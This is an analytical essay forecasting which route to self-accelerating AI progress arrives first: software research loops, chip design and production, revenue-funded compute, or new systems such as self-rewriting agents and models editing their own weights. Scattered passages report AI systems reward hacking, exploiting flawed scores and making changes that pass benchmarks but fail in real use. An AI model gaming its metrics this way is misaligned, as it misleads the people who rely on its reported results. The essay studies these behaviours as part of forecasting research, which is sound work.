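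This argument is strong on which work AI takes over first but weaker on which route arrives first, because a weak software loop could run for years without accelerating. Forethought also expects companies to move on to slower kinds of improvement as the fast ones run out, beginning with chip designs that existing factories can make. If software disappointed, companies would then move money and automated researchers into chips. A forecaster who estimates route B's hazard for 2032 should account for this shift, since the estimate already assumes that software has not succeeded by then.

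### Whether the loop speeds up by itself

The arithmetic of doublings given earlier follows from two assumptions. Let R be all the research done so far. If each doubling of R brings r doublings of software efficiency, then

A ∝ R^r

The other assumption is that, on fixed chips, the automated workforce grows in proportion to A, which holds if software that makes models cheaper to train makes them cheaper to run to the same extent. Research therefore accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

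dR/dt ∝ A

Differentiating the first expression gives dA/dt ∝ R^(r − 1) × dR/dt. Since R is proportional to A^(1/r), this becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − 1/r) × A, and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

Growth speeds up only if r is above 1, because only then is the exponent positive. When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster than the automated workforce grows.

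Some papers use r for a different exponent, so values of r can't be compared across papers without checking the equations. If the equation is dA/dt ∝ A^x, the threshold for acceleration is also 1, but x equals 2 − 1/r, so an r of 0.4 becomes an x of −0.5. If the exponent applies to the growth rate instead, the threshold is 0, and an r of 1.2 becomes 0.17.

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing the growth of research input with the growth of efficiency. Suppose cumulative research on some kind of AI rose sixteenfold over a decade, which is four doublings. If the computing power needed for a given result fell to 1/32 of its original level over the same period, efficiency doubled five times, and r would be 5/4, or 1.25. Epoch AI's estimates across several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5.

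Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted the historical evidence in several ways, partly to include kinds of progress other than efficiency. Their central estimate, which Forethought uses, is 1.2 doublings for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Counting only cognitive input matters because past researchers also had growing computing power for experiments, which an automated workforce on fixed chips would not have.

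The range covers very different outcomes. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling after full automation took one month.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | about 1,500 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |
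| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 months |

The figure of 1,500 years shows that a weak loop slows almost to a stop if nobody adds chips or researchers. It is not a forecast, because people would add both long before then. At the central estimate, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the last, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. The table also leaves out training time. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, doubling times could not keep shrinking below a month unless companies learned to train models much faster or got most of their gains after training.

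Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop can sustain acceleration. This is slightly lower than the chance implied by Davidson and Houlden's range, which is about 60% that r is above 1 if the range is a 90% interval and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Both figures apply only once AI does all the research. Forethought's also excludes human obstacles such as regulation and war, which would lower it.

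An acceleration can count as an arrival even if it is short. Route A would therefore arrive first in a scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, where software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude (the ten doublings in the table) and then slows, and chips drive a later acceleration.

### Code and research judgement

A common objection is that the hard part of research is deciding which ideas to try, which results to trust and when to give up, rather than writing code. If AI can run any experiment but cannot choose a good one, people still have to make those decisions, which limits how fast research can go.

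OpenAI's own data give this objection some support. 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* (2026), a Chinese account of the data, reports that agents took on more of every category of research work between January and August 2026, but that decisions about what to do, or whether to continue, still made up a very small share of their output. Code for research and infrastructure increased the most, by 198,200 tokens (word fragments) a day for each researcher. Output is a poor measure of judgement, though, because a person can make the most important decision of the month in one sentence. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says plainly that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

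One of Anthropic's answers is that AI research needs less inspiration than outsiders imagine. Ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, and it would help explain why research has sped up while people still choose the directions.

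Anthropic also argues that AI would bring "compounding acceleration" even if it never acquired good judgement, because each person could direct far more work. That seems too strong. Under Amdahl's law, the compounding stops unless the human share of the work keeps shrinking. But companies can shrink that share. When Claude began to produce more code than Anthropic's engineers could review, the company introduced an automated reviewer. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Although it would have missed the rest, it shows how a company can use AI to ease its own bottlenecks.

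Research judgement may be one more skill that models acquire. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point, asked each for the next step, and had another Claude model compare the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

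Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64% figure does not show that the model has better judgement than the staff. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage.

A longer test comes closer to real research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen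 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research people can turn into problems with a reliable score. AI already does very well on those problems, although Huxiu gives several examples of systems that learned to exploit a flawed score instead of improving. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

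### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecast dates for two milestones on this route. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

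The group's model, released in December 2025, starts from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon of Claude models rose from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. Each forecaster guesses how long the horizon must be for an Automated Coder. The model converts that horizon into the effective compute required and projects when a company will reach it, accounting for growth in chips and research staff and for AI's help with research along the way.

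Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because new models had continued a fast trend.

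Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought necessary, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, which is a good part of the shift.

The forecasters knew that the required horizon was a guess, and in mid-2026 they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, with the gain doubling every five months. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the current uplift is instead 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the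 same calculation gives about 44 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well.

The new methods made the dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave nearly the same answer, but he had chosen the inputs for each himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A third forecaster in the group put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after deciding that the model's figures were too confident. The group also began to simulate the time it takes to train each new AI model, which made very fast progress after the milestone less likely.

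Others expect automation sooner. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is almost fully automated by the end of that year.

### From a milestone date to a hazard

None of these dates is a forecast of route A's arrival. A company could lay off every software engineer and still need people to decide what to study, so full automation in Eth and Davidson's sense, meaning systems that could replace any remote research worker, may come later. The AI Futures dates also assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible, so a forecaster has to account separately for the chance of a deliberate halt. Even once AI does all the research, the feedback loop may be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

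The third forecaster's figures illustrate the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that full automation comes two years after an Automated Coder, that the loop then has a 50% chance of being strong enough, and that a strong loop begins to accelerate immediately. Route A's standalone probability is then 30% by January 2032 and 40% by January 2037. The average hazard is about 0.07 a year for the five years from the start of 2027 and 0.03 a year for the next five.

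The hazard falls because the longer we wait without an arrival, the more likely it is that this route has already been tried and failed. If there has been no arrival by January 2032, there is a 43% chance that companies have already automated their research and found that the loop does not sustain itself. In that case, more years of the same research would not help.

News about automation would change the hazard abruptly. If a strong loop would become apparent within a year, the chance of an arrival in the year after full automation is 50%, many times higher than in an ordinary year. If the doublings took longer and longer during that year, the hazard would drop almost to zero, even though AI was doing all the work. A milestone date is mainly useful for forecasting when this period of higher hazard begins.

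Changing the date when the window opens has a fairly small effect on route A's chance of coming first. Suppose the window opens in four and a half years, and chips and other kinds of system have a combined hazard of 0.05 a year until then. The chance that no rival arrives before the window opens is 80%, so with a 50% chance of a strong loop, route A has a 40% chance of coming first. If the window opens eighteen months earlier, about as large a change as Kokotajlo made in early 2026, that rises to 43%. Raising the chance of a strong loop to 60% then takes it to 52%. A better estimate of r would therefore improve the forecast of which route arrives first more than a better date for the end of human coding would.

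## The case that chips and factories are needed

Forethought's estimate for the software loop implies an even chance that automated researchers would make slower and slower progress without new chips. In that case, AI could still accelerate its own development, but only once it also improved chips, built more of them or earned the money to buy them. Many who expect this outcome accept that AI will be able to do research, but doubt that it can make much progress without more computers to test its ideas.

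### Why software gains might run down

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025) argues that research needs experiments as well as researchers' effort. Experiments use computing power, and extra researchers are worth less when they have to wait for results. The paper accepts that a software-only acceleration would be about as likely as not if effort were the only input.

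Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if the same figure held for researchers and experiments, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. This is because a fixed amount of computing power for experiments would limit how much extra researchers could add. If researchers and experiments started with equal weight, ten times as many researchers would produce 2.4 times as much research, a hundred times as many would produce 3.7 times as much, and no number of them could produce more than about five times as much.

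Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge, and a car factory is a distant comparison. They also point out that computing power for AI experiments and AI software efficiency have both grown about three- to fourfold a year. That fits their view, but it would also happen if the same investment paid for both. They observed, too, that better programming tools had never sped up research dramatically. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 weaken that point, although Tadepalli attributes much of the speed-up METR found to extra computing power.

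If Erdil and Barnett are right, a company that can't run enough experiments has to get more chips, and making chips is physical work. AI can speed up that work only if it is used throughout the chip industry, and probably also in the industries that supply it.

### Better chips from existing factories

An AI chip contains many copies of the circuits that add and multiply numbers. In the chip technology loop, an AI model might redesign one of these circuits to do the same work in less space. Engineers check the new version and include it in the next chip. At tape-out, they send the finished design to a factory, which makes the chips, and data centres install them. An AI company can then train a stronger model or run more copies of its current one, and use either to look for the next improvement.

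OpenAI has completed most of this loop with Jalapeño, its first in-house chip. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the company began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. One change made a multiplier about 15% smaller and let it finish in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' suggestions reduced the area of the basic circuit elements by about 13% in one of the chip's two main types of computing unit and 10% in the other. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

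OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from design to tape-out and that its models accelerated the work. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that this halved the usual development time. How much of the saving came from AI is uncertain. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the companies disclosed few details, and gives late 2026 as the start of deployment. An idea from an early-2025 model therefore takes nearly two years to reach a data centre. In that time, the software loop could have completed about seven rounds of three months each.

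The next round may be quicker. In November 2026, OpenAI described similar work on AMD processors and a test in which its models design a whole processor core from a written specification. Ifeng reports gains of up to 14% in a combined measure of power use, speed and size on parts of AMD's flagship AI chip. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture.

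These are real improvements to commercial hardware, but 14% is the best result for individual parts of a chip, and doubling performance would take more than five such gains in a row. Software for the same hardware has improved faster. OpenAI found that AI-written code for Jalapeño ran selected parts of a language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. A company can use better code without waiting for a factory, so this gain belongs to the software loop.

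OpenAI's Jalapeño chip runs finished models and isn't designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). That matters less for self-improvement, because automated researchers are themselves finished models, and cheaper chips let a lab run more of them.

Google designs chips for both training and running models, and it uses AI to help design them. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, although other specialists dispute how far it beat existing tools. Two of its creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to create a loop in which AI designs the chips used to train AI. Nobody has closed that loop yet. A survey, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) ("Recursive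 self-improvement"), counts chip design among the areas where AI shows partial self-improvement, but finds that people and engineering checks still dominate the work.

The case for this loop rests mostly on history. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, compared with its central estimate of 1.2 for software. But some of that research input was laboratories and test equipment, and AI would at first supply only the thinking. If doubling the thinking alone achieves less than a fifth as much as doubling everything, it would produce less than one doubling of computing power per dollar, and the loop would be too weak to accelerate. Returns will probably also fall as chips approach physical limits. Even so, Forethought thinks more than one doubling is likely, and gives the loop about a 65% chance of sustaining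 acceleration by itself.

About two orders of magnitude of the room for improvement lie within current chip technology. That hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings, enough for an arrival. The other four orders of magnitude would require chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

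Better chips also have to replace or outnumber the old ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of the stock, so a new design could spread quickly. But outside money pays for much of this growth, and with a fixed budget the same design would spread more slowly.

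### Robots that build factories

The chip production loop works even if chips never improve, because it makes more of them. Once robots do every job in the supply chain and also build more robots, output keeps doubling at regular intervals, as it does when r equals 1.

If the robots also get better at their work, each doubling takes less time than the last. Scarcity slows the doublings, since miners use the richest ores first, but Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for this. It therefore gives this loop about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the highest of the three loops.

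The loop is likely to be slow at first. As an illustration, suppose that the whole system of robots and factories takes three years to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take about eight years. Using all the room that Forethought estimates for energy captured on Earth, about five orders of magnitude, takes about 25 years. If the doublings never got shorter, it would take 50. (Capturing all the energy of the sun would add another nine orders of magnitude.)

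Much faster doubling is physically possible. A fruit fly population, brains included, can double in days, though a fly's brain can't run a language model. Forethought also expects AI to shorten the delays step by step. Robots that can only install a factory's final parts would save time long before robots could build the machines that make chip factory equipment.

There is little evidence that AI is close to automating chip production. In one physical experiment surveyed by 虎嗅网, an AI system called JARVIS worked through the full cycle for an electronic filter that removes a 60 Hz signal, and got a strong result on its first attempt. That is a useful step for automated hardware research, but a chip factory involves thousands of harder jobs, many done by suppliers in other countries.

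### Revenue that buys computing power

AI can also increase its own computing power by making money. A company releases a better model, customers pay more for it, and the company spends the revenue on chips to train the next model, run experiments and operate more automated researchers. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes OpenAI's strategy as a similar cycle, in which better models lead to better products, the products bring demand and use, and what the company learns from these helps it improve the whole system again.

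Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same loop can describe one company or a whole economy. One company can usually buy more chips without changing their price much. When every AI company tries to buy more, they compete for the same factories' output, and some of the extra money only raises prices. The loop then depends on how fast the chip industry can expand.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs rather than research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and private research accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in output per hour since 1988. Automating ordinary jobs would enlarge the economy, which could then invest more in chips, power and data centres. They think this "general automation explosion" could eventually make economic growth at least ten times as fast as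 it is today.

They also expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. To support this, they examined 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who work mostly at computers and have already handed over much of their coding to AI. The argument applies better to chip research, where someone has to run experiments on real materials and machines.

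Chips made by an industry that people run are an outside input, even when AI revenue pays for them. The revenue loop therefore belongs to route B only when AI also designs or makes the additional chips. A forecaster who counted all purchases from AI revenue as part of the loop would get earlier dates, but for a different event.

### How two weak loops can accelerate together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The loops have to be assessed together because progress in software can help chip research, and vice versa.

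The precise condition uses a table of numbers called the feedback matrix, M. Each entry gives the percentage change in the pace of one kind of progress when the level of another rises by 1%:

M_ij = d log(dX_i/dt) / d log X_j

Here X₁ could be software efficiency and X₂ computing power. The following values are invented for illustration.

| | 1% more software efficiency | 1% more computing power |
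|---|---|---|
| Change in the pace of software improvement | +0.7% | +0.6% |
| Change in the pace of adding computing power | +0.4% | +0.5% |

The 0.7 describes the software loop alone. If computing power stays fixed and software efficiency rises by 1%, software improves only 0.7% faster in absolute terms, so its percentage growth rate falls. The 0.5 means that the hardware loop's percentage growth rate would also fall if it ran alone. The other two entries measure how much each loop speeds up the other. The 0.6 reflects the extra experiments and automated researchers that more computing power can run, and the 0.4 reflects the more capable chip designers that better software provides.

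Now suppose software efficiency rises by 3% and computing power by 2%. The pace of software improvement rises by 0.7 × 3% + 0.6 × 2%, or 3.3%. The pace of adding computing power rises by 0.4 × 3% + 0.5 × 2%, or 2.2%. Each pace rises by more than the corresponding level, so both growth rates go up, although neither loop would produce this result alone.

In each case, the rise in the pace is 1.1 times the rise in the level. That multiplier is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, the larger solution of

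λ² − (0.7 + 0.5)λ + (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4) = 0

The solutions are 1.1 and 0.1. Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. For a single loop, the matrix has one entry, and the condition is that x in dA/dt ∝ A^x must be greater than 1.

The result depends heavily on how much AI contributes to chips. If better software raised the pace of adding computing power by 0.2% instead of 0.4%, the eigenvalue would be 0.96 and growth would slow. With the other entries fixed, the tipping point is 0.25%, so Route B arrives in this example when AI's contribution to chip design or production passes that value. Even at 0.4%, the acceleration is gentle. Each doubling of software efficiency eventually takes about 5.5% less time than the last, before counting factory delays.

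A small amount of automation in other sectors may be enough for runaway growth if software research is already fully automated. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated. Growth became infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the date is best read as the point by which growth would have hit limits that the model leaves out. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. A forecaster who waits for fully automated chip factories before giving route B a substantial hazard may therefore be too late.

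### Likely to accelerate, but late

Forethought estimates about a 75% chance that software and chip technology together can sustain acceleration, and about a 90% chance that all three loops together can. If the strengths of the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would already be 82.5%. The lower estimate of 75% implies that the two tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because good ideas might become harder to find in both fields.

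The probabilities rise with each added loop because the larger sets include the smaller ones. Subtracting a set's probability from that of the next larger set gives the probability that the larger set is the first that would be enough.

| Loops that AI has taken over | Chance that they can accelerate | Chance that no smaller set was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% | 25% |
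| Software, chip technology and chip production | 90% | 15% |
| No acceleration even with all three | | 10% |

If a smaller set of loops is enough for acceleration, it will normally accelerate first, because AI takes over software before chips and the smaller set has shorter delays. Route B covers only the second and third rows, so it gets 40% and route A gets 50%. This is true even though all three loops together are much more likely to accelerate than software alone.

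These figures leave out human obstacles and allow unlimited time. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the feedback loops outside algorithms may take five to 20 years instead of a few months. It also argues that the case for an acceleration is more robust than most people realise. In Forethought's most gradual scenario, acceleration needs all three loops and starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, so its early years would look much like ordinary growth.

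A ten-year forecast would therefore give route B much less than 40%. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the cases in the second row and a tenth of those in the third begin to accelerate within ten years. Route B's chance of coming first by then would be about 14%, and most of the rest of the 40% would move to "no arrival by the horizon".

Erdil and Barnett consider a software-only acceleration unlikely, so they would not accept the 50% for software. If that figure were 20% and the other two stayed the same, route B would have a 70% chance of coming first in the long run. Within ten years, on the same timing assumptions, it would have a 29% chance of coming first, compared with at most 20% for software. The most likely outcome, with a probability of at least 51%, would be that neither had arrived by then.

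## The case for a different kind of system

Route C, acceleration in a different kind of system, might start with a program that rewrites itself, a new learning method, a large collective of agents or a brain emulation. There is little evidence that any of these will lead to self-improving AI soon. Route C could still matter even if they are all unlikely, because it also includes systems nobody has thought of yet.

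### Programs that rewrite themselves

A program that modifies itself, like Yudkowsky's seed AI, needs a way to tell a good change from a bad one. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so more recent systems test each change instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, maintains a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Sakana AI reports that the system more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, gaining 30 percentage points. The rewrites left the agents' language model unchanged and altered only the harness, the surrounding code that controls the model's search, memory, tools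 and checks.

Skill at software engineering is only a rough guide to skill at improving AI, so *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIDE², a system that selects agents for how well they do AI research. An inner agent receives some code and a score to raise, and edits the code until it has used up a fixed budget. An outer agent reads the inner agent's own code and past results, then proposes a rewrite of that agent. AIDE² runs the rewritten agent on a set of research tasks and grades its solutions on data the agent has never seen. If the grade beats the best so far, the outer agent works from the new version in the next round. Because every version gets the same budget, an agent can't raise its grade by using more resources.

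In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the system, developed its production agent over two years, and that agent scored 0.749. In two repeat runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The gains carried over to other work. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the improvement wasn't steady. On a separate set of tasks, writing code for AI chips, the rate of "reward hacking" (raising the measured score without a matching real gain) fell from 55% to 32%.

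Most of the rewrites were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its entire history into its main prompts. The final agent maintains several approaches and works from a short summary, so its prompts are typically between a seventh and a fiftieth as long. It also has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule, it had never changed a choice.

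All of this falls short of recursive self-improvement in two ways. The models stayed fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. And the outer agent in the main run was always Weco's production agent, so the improved agents never carried out the next round of improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" to see whether an improved agent is also a better improver. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of three runs of 50 steps each, and the production agent in charge of three more. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs each are too few, and more would have cost too much.

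Even a clear win would have shown only one round of faster improvement, not an acceleration. Both averages also ended close to the main run's 0.778, which might mean there is a limit to how much a better harness can get out of a fixed model. A company could get past such a limit by putting the harness around its next model, but then the acceleration would probably count as route A.

Sakana AI has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for this kind of research. It believes self-improvement is possible with modest computing power, which would let many more countries and organisations attempt it. If it is right, route C would depend less on chip investment than the other routes. But AIDE² ran on models from Anthropic and Google, so the loop was cheap partly because other companies had already paid for the training. Sakana AI also lists problems it has seen in its own systems, including changes that pass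 benchmarks but fail in real use.

### Models that edit their own weights

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers normally adjust by training, so a better harness doesn't change it. In November 2026, several groups of researchers published experiments in which language models wrote changes to their own weights without any training.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, and submitted it in the other three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

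Much of this gain seems to have come from the model finishing its answers. The original model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and on one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edit added the same small amount to one setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the limit. The edit may therefore have let the model use an ability it already had. Each session also started from the original weights, so gains could not accumulate across sessions.

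In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had each edited model write the next edit. In each round, the model made eight attempts, and the system kept the best one if it raised the score on 500 hidden problems. Over five rounds, the score rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. Some of this gain is probably luck, since the system picked the best of eight attempts. On a separate test, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, but Zhang and Li give no margin of error.

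Neither experiment shows whether editing made the model a better editor. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters. The model's edits raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.8% to as much as 62.2%. But when the researchers had the original model write all the edits and applied them only to the copy that solved the problems, the results were about as good on average.

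Random edits also did surprisingly well. In a direct comparison on GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8% and the best self-edited model scored 31.9%. On MATH500, a harder test, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search with the same budget found no improvement. The small model showed little understanding of its edits, and gave "The cost of one chair is $11" as its full explanation for one that worked.

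A much stronger editor finds better edits. Ling and colleagues report that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the same small model, its edit scored 49.5% on MATH500, while the best self-edited model reached 32.2%. Editing skill also seems to grow with model size. Fan and colleagues found that models with 4 and 9 billion parameters broke when they tried to edit themselves. So a model that became much more capable would probably become a better editor, but the gap in capability between the small model and GPT-6 Astra is far larger than any gain self-editing has produced. The hazard for this kind of loop should therefore be low for now, and there would be good reason to raise it if an edited model clearly outperformed the original at editing.

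### New learning methods and collectives of agents

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it treats as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The pathways are larger scale, a shift to a new kind of algorithm, collectives of many agents, and recursive improvement.

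A forecaster can't treat these four as competing risks. They all begin after human-level AI, whereas self-sustaining acceleration might begin earlier. The four also "do not block each other", and progress on one can speed up the rest. Recursive improvement could work through a collective or lead to the new algorithm.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish between a paradigm shift and an evolution of today's methods. Better memory, or learning that continues after training, would be an evolution, and an arrival that relied on it would normally still count as route A. A paradigm shift might involve a completely new architecture, or hardware that works more like neurons. They write that such shifts are nearly impossible to predict, but that forecasters shouldn't dismiss them for that reason. They think a shift is most likely once the current approach has reached its limits.

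Route C's hazard should therefore depend on what happens to route A. As an illustration, suppose that AI takes over all software research in year 4, that the software loop has a 50% chance of being strong enough, and that a strong loop accelerates at once. If a new learning method has a constant hazard of 0.01 a year, its chance of coming first within ten years is 7%, ignoring chips. But if the software loop turned out to be weak, companies would have a huge automated workforce and a strong reason to look for something new. If that raised the hazard to 0.05 a year from year 4, the chance would be 16%. A method invented by automated researchers would still count towards route C.

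A collective could improve itself through the division of labour. Agents that specialise can do the same work with fewer resources, and the group can use what it saves to run more agents, which can then specialise further. Human societies became more capable partly in this way. But specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, with copies of one general model following different instructions. Their gains often come from working in parallel, and these gains don't compound because twice as many agents need about twice as much computing power. Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination. With a fixed supply of chips, a collective could accelerate only if specialisation kept saving more resources than coordination used.

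### Brain emulation and the tails of two forecasts

The contest between brain emulation and other kinds of AI is probably the oldest such contest. The economist Robin Hanson expected emulation to win and bet on it at even odds against Joshua Fox. He argued that complex systems such as languages and legal codes contain so much accumulated detail that it rarely makes sense to redesign them from scratch, and that the same is true of the human mind.

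Hanson made another bet with Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Epoch AI paper on broad automation. On 20 October 2024, the 71 people who had answered Barnett's question on the prediction site Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

On 16 October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) put the chance that the first human-level digital intelligence will be a brain emulation at 1%. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, the question has no valid answer if no such intelligence, emulated or not, arrives before 2060, so the 1% assumes that one does.

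The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073 on 29 October 2025, the same as two weeks earlier, when the range was January 2042 to 2207. For the first general AI system, Metaculus' median in the second half of 2026 was 8 November 2030, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036.

The medians are 43 years apart, but the chance that emulation comes first depends on the tails. If the two dates are independent, that chance is

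P(emulation first) = ∫ f_E(t) · S_G(t) dt

Here f_E(t) is the probability density for emulation arriving at time t, and S_G(t) is the probability that general AI has not arrived by then. The product is large only when emulation is reasonably likely to arrive and general AI is still missing. If the ranges cover the middle half of each forecast, as Metaculus's usually do, general AI has a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, and emulation has a 75% chance of arriving after January 2042. Emulation can come first only if it is unusually early or general AI is unusually late. Moving emulation's median from 2073 to 2150 would hardly change its chance of coming first if its early tail stayed the same.

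If we fit lognormal distributions to these dates and treat the two dates as independent, emulation has about a 13% chance of coming first. The forecasters put it at 1%. Some of the gap may arise because the questions used different definitions and attracted different people at different times. But the main reason is probably that the dates aren't independent. In many of the futures where emulation arrives early, general AI has already arrived and helped with the neuroscience. Those futures bring the expected date of emulation forward without adding to its chance of coming first.

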